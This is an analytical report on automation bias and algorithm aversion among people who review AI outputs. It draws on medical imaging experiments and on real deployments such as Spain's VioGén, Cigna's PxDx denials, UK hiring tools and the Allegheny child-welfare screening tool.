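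*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared mammogram reading with and without a commercial AI product. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and then read the same 60 with it six weeks later. Cameras tracked their eyes both times. The software marked any region it scored at 10 or more on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers chose the cases so that the software was wrong on 28 of them, missing 14 cancers and raising 14 false alarms.

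On the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it, or from about 10 cancers found to five or six.

Their eye movements changed much less, with 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) per second on these cases instead of 0.47. That change seems too small to explain the missed cancers by itself. Some readers may have looked directly at a tumour and dismissed it because it had no mark, while the rest may never have looked there. Dismissing a tumour for that reason would be strong automation bias.

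*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), another eye-tracking study of mammography, reports a more favourable result. With AI support, radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately, and they looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. Concentrating on marked areas is efficient if the marks are in the right place. But Taib and colleagues saw changes in gaze only when the AI was wrong, so the two studies' findings on visual search are not fully consistent.

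Surprisingly, the NHS readers cleared more healthy women with AI than without it on the 14 cases where the software raised a false alarm, and their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these cases, a normal mammogram on which six of the 10 readers marked something for recall when unaided. Only two did with AI, although the software had put three marks on the images, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Perhaps the low scores reassured readers about things they had already noticed.

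This was a small pilot study in which everyone read mammograms without AI first. Hall (2026) mentions in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers had little experience using AI. Readers who use a program every day may learn where it fails, or they may come to trust it more.

False AI marks can mislead less experienced radiologists. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall that can burst. On 10 of the scans, a commercial program had marked something harmless, such as a normal loop in a vessel, as a possible aneurysm. The table shows how often the radiologists were certain that these spots were not aneurysms.

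| Readers | Without AI | With the false mark |
|---|---|---|
| Three residents | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Three board-certified radiologists | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Three board-certified neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The residents also recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the 30 false findings, compared with nine when unaided. But they gained the most from the software too. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while the more experienced groups were already close to 100% unaided. Without the software, residents would avoid its false marks but miss aneurysms that it had helped them find.

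Some of the extra follow-up may not be due to automation bias. Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. A doctor who orders a scan for that reason has not been misled, and more practice at recognising aneurysms would not change the decision.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in Milan, led by Filippo Pesapane, that tested subtler errors. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's categories by one step without telling them. When the radiologists saw the altered category before deciding, they followed it 36.1% of the time. When they decided first, they changed a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 33.9% of the altered cases.

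Both rates fell to about 17% or 18% when the radiologists also saw heatmaps, coloured overlays showing which parts of the image had most influenced the AI. But they saw the heatmaps in the last of three rounds with the same mammograms, so familiarity with the cases could explain some of the improvement.

### An AI that gets steadily worse

In these imaging experiments, the software was wrong on some cases and right on others. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) studied whether doctors would notice a system breaking down. They call their 48 participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. The rest were 19 residents and 11 more experienced doctors.

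Each participant classified 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of 10, with two visual displays of each sound. The researchers told participants that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation. In fact, they had edited its recommendations so that its accuracy was 90% in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and 0% in the fourth.

Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation first. The other half had to classify the sound themselves, then saw the recommendation and could revise their answer. This is cognitive forcing, a technique meant to make people think before the software can influence them. It also let the researchers measure that group's unaided accuracy.

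Average assisted accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, participants did worse than the AI they were checking, which was right 90% of the time. In the other three blocks, when the AI no longer worked well, they did better than the AI but worse than unaided participants. Their review therefore failed one of the two benchmarks for specialist review, the accuracy of the AI alone and that of the unaided doctor, in every block.

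Every AI recommendation in the last block was wrong, so a participant who reversed them all would have scored 100%. Participants gave the same wrong answer as the AI in about 42% of cases, though they would have got some of those wrong without it. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

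Cognitive forcing, which had participants classify the sound before seeing the AI's answer, did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, participants in that group were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, so anyone in the cognitive forcing group who switched to its answer gave up a correct one. This is strong automation bias, because they had already reached the right answer by listening to the recording.

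Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants wrongly doubted themselves rather than the software. In the cognitive forcing group, participants' confidence in their first answers fell faster during the experiment than their trust in the AI, although those answers did not become significantly less accurate. Someone who has heard that a system is 96% accurate may reasonably doubt their own judgment when the system keeps contradicting them. Repeated contradictions might also explain why the cognitive forcing group did worse at the end, but the experiment did not test this.

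The design makes the last block hard to interpret. All participants met the blocks in the same order, so the AI's decline coincided with tiredness and practice. In the last block the researchers also paired each sound with pictures from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong, so they cannot tell how much of the drop came from the wrong recommendations and how much from the mismatch. Tiredness and the mismatch probably do not explain the whole drop, because unaided accuracy stayed stable even though the first answers in that block used the same mismatched material, but only 24 people gave those answers. Real malfunctions may also be more subtle or intermittent. A doctor with a patient in the room also has more information than a recording provides.

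### Giving up a correct judgment

Rosbach and colleagues measured the same kind of reversal among 28 trained pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The AI was a working model that was very accurate on about half the images and very inaccurate on many of the others. An estimate counted as correct if it correctly placed the percentage above or below 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing.

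According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the experts adopted an AI recommendation that contradicted their earlier judgment in 67 of 560 assisted estimates. The change helped in 29 cases and did harm in 38, or about 7% of the assisted estimates. On average, though, their estimates were closer to the truth with the AI than without it. These results can both occur because a correction from 80% to 60% greatly improves the average without crossing the 25% line, while a slip from 24% to 26% crosses it but barely affects the average.

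The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including the many on which the AI was right, so the chance that an expert follows a wrong output must be higher. However, some of the 38 changes may have had little to do with the AI. Pathologists are known to disagree about tumour cell percentages, and a pathologist who rereads the same image two weeks later may well give a different number. A second round without AI would have shown how often that happens.

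A measure called weight of advice shows how far people move towards a recommendation:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{AI estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means they adopted its estimate. Someone who first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the AI a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's prediction influenced the final estimates almost as much as the experts' own first estimates did.

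Rosbach and colleagues note that giving advice half the weight is generally rational when the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate. But if the true figure in the example is 15%, the person who moved from 20% to 30% has crossed the 25% line in the wrong direction and counts as a case of automation bias. Averaging will produce some errors like this, even if it prevents more errors than it causes.

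Jovchevski and colleagues consider a similar objection, that an unsure expert who defers to a system with a good record is being rational. They reply that trust is excessive when the system's actual performance doesn't warrant it, however unsure the person feels. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy. The officer knows that the scoring system was trained on data with too few gig workers, but defers to its high-risk label because it is usually right.

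The reply is convincing for the loan officer, who had a specific reason to distrust that score. It is less convincing for the pathologists, who had to treat all the AI's outputs alike unless they could recognise the images on which it was badly wrong.

It is also unclear how much people's willingness to follow advice depends on its coming from a machine. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a trust game in which only 6% of players who had judged their partner very unlikely to cooperate did so themselves without advice, but 44% cooperated when an AI recommended it. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. In a medical experiment described by Sánchez, however, wrong advice reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. Doctors may be inclined to take advice from either source when they are uncertain.

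### Rejecting correct output

People often give advice too little weight. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved on average only about 30% of the way towards outside advice, when moving halfway would generally be rational. General practitioners assessing cancer risk with an AI moved about 54% of the way, so doctors do not always underweight AI advice.

Kahn and colleagues counted both kinds of mistake in one experiment. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

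On the easier trials, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues count every such rejection as algorithm aversion, but some of these participants were probably just confident in their first answer.

The researchers suggest that military education and familiarity with AI may explain why the cadets did better. Skill at the task may also explain the difference. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, hardly better than guessing. The two groups also took the survey three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

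The cadets changed their answer 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the public made almost no distinction. Giving more weight to a better-tested adviser is generally a good habit, but both kinds of adviser in this experiment gave right and wrong advice, so the description could not help anyone spot a wrong recommendation.

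Sánchez reports a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impressions, or they may have asked the model poor questions and never seen its best answers. The trial did not measure which happened, so it shows that physicians using GPT-4 fell short of the accuracy it reached alone, but not that they were averse to its advice.

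The evidence on which specialists are most averse to AI advice is mixed. In the study of Barrett's oesophagus, experienced examiners seemed especially reluctant to trust correct indications. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* reports the opposite pattern. Medical students and primary care doctors diagnosed middle-ear infections with an invented AI, and the most experienced doctors were both readier to accept a correction and harder to mislead. The index of how far participants kept to wrong diagnoses when the AI was right was 1.1 for students and 0.68 for doctors with at least 11 years' experience. The index for being misled by wrong advice was 1.4 for students and 0.9 for those doctors.

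### What changes the rate

Experience reduces automation bias in most of these studies, but it seems to protect people better against false marks than against missing ones. Kim and colleagues' neuroradiologists were not swayed by false marks, while the NHS readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, lost nearly half of the cancers that the AI had not marked. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a 1998 aviation study in which experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones. An expert can examine a marked spot and recognise it as harmless, but has no particular spot to examine when the AI marks nothing. The pattern is tentative because it rests on different tasks and a handful of readers.

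In the pathology study, experts who were more confident when working alone relied less on the AI, while those who were more confident when using the AI relied on it more. A reviewer's confidence in a finished report is therefore poor evidence that they checked the AI's contribution, because the confidence may have come from agreeing with the AI.

Time pressure did not make harmful reversals more frequent among the pathologists, but it made the resulting errors larger and increased the AI's influence. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree, with some finding less reliance on automation when time is short. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions from an AI when a correction took extra work, and when they viewed AI more favourably.

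Clinicians still follow wrong AI advice when they know the AI can be wrong. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. In chest X-ray research cited in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

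These experiments differ from ordinary work most in how often the AI is wrong. Researchers need many wrong outputs to measure anything with a few readers, so they select cases or alter the output. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) used one of the lower error rates in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, and their sham AI was still wrong on 12 of 90 chest X-rays.

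| Study | Share of wrong outputs | Where the wrong outputs came from |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues | 13% | Sham AI |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 30%, after 10 correct cases | Simulated AI |
| Pesapane and colleagues | 30% altered | Real categories shifted by one step |
| Taib and colleagues | 47% | Commercial product, selected cases |
| Kim and colleagues | 50% | Commercial product, selected cases |
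| Schlicker and colleagues | 10%, rising to 100% | Edited recommendations |

The AI in the screening example is wrong about 5% of the time, and only about one unmarked scan in 940 shows disease. Reviewers in such a programme would see far fewer wrong outputs than reviewers in these experiments did, but they might follow a larger share of them. Kahn and colleagues quote Lyell and Coiera's finding that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A radiologist who has seen hundreds of correct all-clears in a row has much less reason to be suspicious than a reader who meets a wrong output every few minutes. The experimental percentages could therefore underestimate how often specialists follow a wrong output in practice.

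### Automation bias in the screening example

In the screening example, the AI fails to mark 10 of the 100 patients with disease, and the specialist working alone finds 85% of such patients. If the specialist's errors are independent of the AI's, the specialist would find 8.5 of those 10 on average, and the two together would miss 1.5.

Suppose a "no finding" output makes the specialist miss 40% of the cases they would otherwise have found, slightly less than the loss among the NHS readers. The specialist then finds 5.1 of the 10, and the number missed by both rises from 1.5 to 4.9. The starting figure of 1.5 assumes that the specialist's unaided misses are independent of the AI's. This is probably too optimistic, because a tumour that is hard for the software to detect is often hard for a person to detect too. Of the cancers the AI missed, the NHS readers found 71% unaided and 39% with the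 AI, equivalent to 7.1 and 3.9 of the 10 patients here.

Although automation bias makes the specialist miss 3.4 more patients, the specialist and the AI together still find more than either would alone. If the specialist accepts all 90 correct marks and adds 5.1 patients, the total is 95.1, compared with 90 for the AI alone and 85 for the specialist alone.

Accepting all 90 correct marks would be hard, though, because they are mixed with 495 false alarms. A specialist who wrongly dismissed just four of the 90 would miss more patients than were missed through automation bias. If the specialist rejected correct marks at the Barrett's oesophagus study's rate of nearly 16%, the total found would fall to about 81, fewer than without AI. A manager who responds to missed cancers by telling reviewers to distrust the software could easily make results worse, unless the reviewers distrust its all-clears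 without dismissing more of its correct marks.

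## What reviewers do in routine use

Unlike researchers who run experiments on automation bias, organisations such as police forces and insurers have no list of the wrong outputs. At best, they record how often staff accept an output and how long they spend on it. A high acceptance rate alone is little evidence of how carefully staff review outputs, since they should accept nearly everything an accurate system produces.

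Working conditions also differ from those in a laboratory, and it is hard to predict whether they make reviewers more or less careful. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, suggest that hotline staff may treat a real allegation of child abuse differently from a hypothetical one in a laboratory. Presumably they take more care over the real one. But real stakes also give reviewers a reason to agree with the software. A police officer who accepts a low risk score that later proves wrong has followed the procedure, while one who lowered a high score can defend the change only by citing their own judgment.

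In routine use, caseloads can be far larger and errors much rarer than in an experiment, and reviewers work with the same system for years instead of an afternoon. Over that time they could learn where it fails, but only if they find out which cases they got wrong, and often they don't. For example, an applicant whom a hiring manager wrongly rejects takes a job elsewhere, and the manager doesn't see how well they do it.

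### Police risk scores in Spain

When a woman in Spain reports violence by her partner, police use software called VioGén to estimate the risk that he will attack her again. An officer answers 35 yes-or-no questions, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The questions include whether the man used a weapon and whether he has shown controlling behaviour. VioGén turns the answers into a risk level, and the police choose protection measures linked to that level. At the lowest levels, officers occasionally check on the woman discreetly. Women at higher levels may get regular patrols past their homes, a place in a shelter or an alarm button.

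Officers can raise VioGén's risk level by hand if they think the danger is greater. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit, gives the same percentage, as does a New York Times investigation. All three may rely on the same data, so they should not count as separate confirmations.

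The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that Spain had more than 100,000 active cases in November 2024 and that VioGén rated about 85% of the women as facing little risk. If officers changed one score in 20, they would have changed about 5,000 scores across all active cases. Whether that is too few depends on how many scores were wrong.

Even careful officers might change few scores, because the police themselves enter the answers that produce the score. If a woman is too frightened to mention a knife, the score won't reflect it, and the officer, who doesn't know about it, has no reason to doubt the result. An officer can add only what the questionnaire leaves out, such as the woman's manner or something a neighbour said.

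In 2022, VioGén rated Lobna Hemid, in Madrid, as low risk. The police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Her husband was released after a night in custody and killed her seven weeks later. Because the level of protection follows from the score, the case shows how much depends on whether officers accept it, though one death cannot show how often they wrongly accept a low score.

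The women themselves could sometimes catch an error, but Eticas found that only 35% knew their score. Eticas had offered the Spanish ministry a free internal audit several times since 2018. The ministry took no action, so Eticas examined the system from outside, using reverse engineering and interviews.

Spain overhauled VioGén in January 2025. The 95% figure comes from before the overhaul and does not describe how officers treat the new scores.

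### Job seekers' profiles in Poland

In Polish job centres, managers discouraged advisers from changing the profiling software's results, and the software itself also left advisers little room for judgment. It combined demographic data with answers that the adviser entered during a computer-based interview. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on technology and rights, it gave each entry between 0 and 8 points. The total determined the person's profile, which determined what help they could apply for.

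HIIG, a German internet research institute, notes that the questions sounded open but had fixed answers. For example, the question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 options. If a job seeker gave an answer that wasn't listed, the adviser had to choose the closest option, and the software scored it as if the job seeker had chosen it.

The software put 2% of unemployed people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that people in the third profile had less chance of getting help, and that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be assigned to that profile.

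In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. Advisers may therefore have left profiles unchanged for reasons that had little to do with trust in the software. A warning about automation bias would not help advisers who already doubt the output; they need managers who will let them act on that doubt.

The main challenge came from outside the job centres, when Poland's Human Rights Commissioner referred the system to the Constitutional Court, arguing mainly that parliament should have specified in law which data the system could use. That objection would have applied equally to an accurate system with attentive advisers.

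### Insurance claims denied in about a second

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, has a process called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"). Software checks whether Cigna pays for the billed test or treatment for the patient's diagnosis. If it doesn't, the software marks the claim for denial, and a Cigna medical director, who is a doctor, signs the denial.

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that doctors signed in batches without opening the patients' files, and one described signing 50 in 10 seconds.

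Doctors spent about 100 hours on 300,000 denials over two months, or 1.2 seconds on each. Five minutes each would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of about 75 doctors over the same period. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Even if she had worked on nothing else for eight hours a day, she would have had about 10 seconds per claim. These review times are more informative than an acceptance rate, because even a doctor with good judgment cannot read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds.

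Cigna meant the reviews to be fast. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list of approved pairings, told ProPublica that manual review would be an "administrative hassle". It would also have meant hiring many more doctors. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had handled. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated that the change would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million.

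Cigna Healthcare (2023) replied that the coverage was inaccurate. It says PxDx is simple code-matching software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", that speeds up payment for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. According to Cigna, the review doesn't deny anyone care because it happens after treatment, and most patients pay nothing extra if Cigna denies the claim. The company says it automatically pays the vast majority of claims that go through PxDx, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. When ProPublica asked whether the process let doctors reject claims without examining them, Cigna called that description "incorrect" but gave no details.

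PxDx puts the doctor in much the same position as an AI tool would, with a program proposing a denial and a form to sign, though Cigna may well be right that PxDx isn't AI. The company's other points concern how many people the denials affect and how badly, but don't address what the doctors do before they sign.

The case of Nick van Terheyden, a patient who is himself a doctor, suggests that a doctor's review can matter even when the bill shows a diagnosis for which the policy doesn't cover the test. His physician suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay because the test was not "medically necessary", and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. An independent doctor read the medical record seven months after the test and found that the test was justified. Cigna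 estimated that only 5% of people would appeal against a PxDx denial, so its doctors would seldom hear about their mistakes.

The dispute reached a federal court in California. Cigna's health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued that PxDx met this requirement because doctors controlled it. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading of the requirement, under which software could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) also reports that the judge accepted Cigna's evidence that three of the plaintiffs' claims had never gone through PxDx. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, and a trial was scheduled for November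 2027.

### Job applicants with low scores

Cigna's doctors seem to have treated all their PxDx denials alike, but hiring managers in the UK often review some applicants properly and others hardly at all. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment tools between March 2025 and January 2026. It published the findings in *Recruitment rewired* in March 2026.

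These tools score applicants on their CVs, written answers, interview transcripts or performance in games and tests. Most of the employers considered this decision support, because a manager looked at the scores and chose who went through. The ICO concluded that many were probably making decisions by software alone, at least for the people they rejected.

ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a case study in which a tool rates candidates red, amber or green and shows a manager the ratings alongside the candidates' answers. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but in practice studies the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Under the UK test, a person must have real influence over the decision, so although the manager clicked the button, the software alone rejected the red candidates.

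ICO's *Key findings* describes a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate posts. The manager reviewing them has the authority, the information and the right instructions, but not enough time. At three minutes each, reading every application would take 500 hours, while reading only the 500 that the tool scored highest would take 25. Employers buy the tool to save this time, so a manager who read every application would lose much of the benefit.

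This resembles a screening programme in which radiologists examine only the marked scans. The manager can reject a weak candidate whom the tool scored too high, but will rarely discover a score that is too low. An employer who checked how often managers overrode the tool might find many overrides among the green candidates and wrongly conclude that the review worked for all candidates.

The ICO did not measure how often managers followed the scores or whether they lost good candidates by doing so. Its evidence came from employers who volunteered to talk, and those who expected criticism probably stayed away, so practice elsewhere may be worse. In a survey the ICO cites, 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff said they automated rejections entirely. According to MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026), the ICO has ordered some employers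 to change their practices, and 16 companies have acted on its recommendations.

### Judges who depart from risk scores

In parts of the United States, judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial see a score for the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. Judges override these scores often enough for researchers to study which ones.

De-Arteaga and colleagues review this research. Some studies found that the scores had no effect on the number of people in jail, and others found a much smaller fall than the sharp and lasting one supporters had expected. The researchers largely agree that one reason is that judges vary widely in how far they follow the recommendations.

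The overrides also differed by race. In a 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, Alex Albright found that judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. Judges in whiter counties also followed the scores more closely. The gap between black and white defendants' incarceration rates grew after the state introduced the scores.

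It is hard to tell whether a judge's overrides improve decisions. Unlike a radiologist looking for a tumour that is already there, a judge has no fact to check the score against, because a missed court date lies in the future. If the defendant is detained, nobody can later observe what they would have done if free. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, while most research on algorithm aversion concerns predictions of this kind.

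In a study of Maryland courts, researchers could identify cases where people had made mistakes in working out the recommended sentence. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high. For violent offences, they were more likely to go along with ones that were mistakenly too low. A judge who simply preferred shorter sentences would produce the same pattern without noticing any mistakes. To show that reviewers detect errors, a study needs to find them correcting outputs both when they are too high and when they are too low.

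### Hotline staff who were shown wrong scores

Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a report of abuse or neglect warrants an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to predict, for each child in a report, whether the authorities will later place the child outside the home and whether someone will report the child again. The tool converts each prediction to a number from 1 to 20 and shows the call worker the highest number.

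If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". A worker can still decide against investigating with a supervisor's approval.

The county later discovered a technical fault that made database queries wrongly return zeros, so the calculation could leave out part of a family's history. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores that staff should have seen and compared them with the scores actually shown. Most were equal or close, but some were far apart, which gave the researchers a set of errors that nobody had planted.

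The staff took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it arrived, but they chose different ones. Among cases whose correct placement score was 18 or more, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Reviewers investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake, so they did not follow the label blindly. The gap between correctly and mistakenly labelled cases was larger than nine points, because the 66% includes the mistaken ones.

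Staff did even better with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. For cases that should have carried the mandatory label, the rate of investigation hardly varied with the displayed score, even when the placement score shown was more than 12 points too low.

Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high, and corrected for these only in the highest band. Still, they adjusted in the right direction both when scores were too high and when they were too low, which a general preference for investigating more, or less, would not explain.

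The staff had the caller's description of what was happening to the child, which the faulty calculation had missed. They could also look directly at the county's records, which still showed the family's history correctly when the tool had counted it as zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the staff had time to look, and had learned to interpret these records before the tool existed.

The call may explain why the reviewers handled low scores so well. Unlike a radiologist reading a scan the AI left unmarked, they had a caller to alert them to the danger, whatever the score was.

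The staff compensated for the fault in individual cases but apparently did not identify it. A worker who read about two earlier investigations and sent someone to the house may never have realised that the score was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have identified the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, because a worker could then have seen a zero beside a family with a long history. They also recognise that staff might have trusted the displayed summary and stopped opening the records.

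A "wrong" score here also means one that differs from what the model should have calculated, which is not the same as a wrong prediction about the child. In the 11 to 15 band, more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases. The staff had apparently found families whom social workers also thought needed help. But nobody visited the families they screened out, so the comparison gives no information about the children they missed.

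### Outdated information in military targeting

A reviewer's other sources are useful only if they are up to date. Maven, a military platform built by Palantir, cuts strike planning from hours or days to minutes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it helped American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war on Iran. On that first day, 28 February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed at least 120 children. The Washington Post (2026) wrote in March that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had reportedly found the United States at fault, possibly because of outdated targeting data. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame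 for deadly Iran school strike* adds that reviewers with old information would have had little reason to doubt the target. According to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), an unreleased Pentagon review reportedly cites reliance on Maven, old intelligence and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, and the role of AI in the strike remains unresolved.

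### Where reviewers caught errors

The Allegheny staff are the clearest example of reviewers catching errors, partly because the fault left a record of the correct scores. Spanish officers changed 5% of scores, and those changes may have been excellent. Even so, the cases differ in a few ways that probably matter.

The Allegheny staff had evidence that did not come through the software, and they looked at it before deciding. Cigna's doctors never opened the file, according to the former employees. The hiring managers could open the low scorers' answers with one click but did not read them, so giving reviewers access to the evidence does not ensure that they use it.

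Whether reviewers look at each case depends a good deal on how many they have. De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed fewer than 700 reports a month for the entire hotline. The Cigna doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, or about 60,000 a month, by herself.

The hotline staff also had to consider more than the tool's prediction of what might happen to a child. They decided whether to investigate, taking into account the call, any recent investigations and the staff available, and nobody expected them to follow the score every time. A Cigna doctor, by contrast, received a denial that needed only a signature.

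Making overrides harder seems to deter reviewers less than one might expect. Allegheny's staff needed a supervisor's approval to reject mandatory labels, but they still rejected about a third of them. A supervisor who regularly approves overrides may be less of an obstacle than a manager who discourages them, as some managers did in the Polish job centres.

The county's staff had learned to screen calls without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who started after 2016 would do as well. If not, the hotline could gradually lose its ability to catch errors as experienced staff left, even if the software and rules stayed the same.

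## How biases from developers and data pass through review

Allegheny's hotline staff could check wrong scores against county records that were still correct, but reviewers do not always have such records. Suppose doctors have under-diagnosed a disease in women for years, and a developer trains software on their diagnoses. The software then under-diagnoses women too. Its output matches the old records, and a doctor trained by the people who wrote those records agrees with it. This is inherited bias, a systematic error that enters an AI system through its developers' choices or its data and reaches the reviewer in the output.

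### Where bias enters

American health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients to whom one widely used product gave the same risk score. Correcting this disparity would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

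The error came from the outcome the developers chose to predict. The programmes were meant for patients with the greatest need, but the software predicted what each patient would cost. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that, because access to care is unequal, white patients are more likely to seek treatment and so cost more than equally sick patients from racial minorities. For example, two women may have equally severe diabetes, but one sees a specialist every month while the other has no clinic nearby and goes twice a year. The second woman costs less and gets a lower score, though she may need the help more.

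The software did well at the task its developers had set, which was predicting costs. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, it predicted them equally well for Black and white patients. The labels were correct as records of cost and biased only as a measure of need, so anyone who checked the software's accuracy against the recorded costs would have found nothing wrong.

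Developers decide which outcome an algorithm predicts, so they can change it. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a new outcome that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. By one measure, this reduced the bias by 86%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the original study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, but the manufacturer's check suggests the problem was not confined to that centre.

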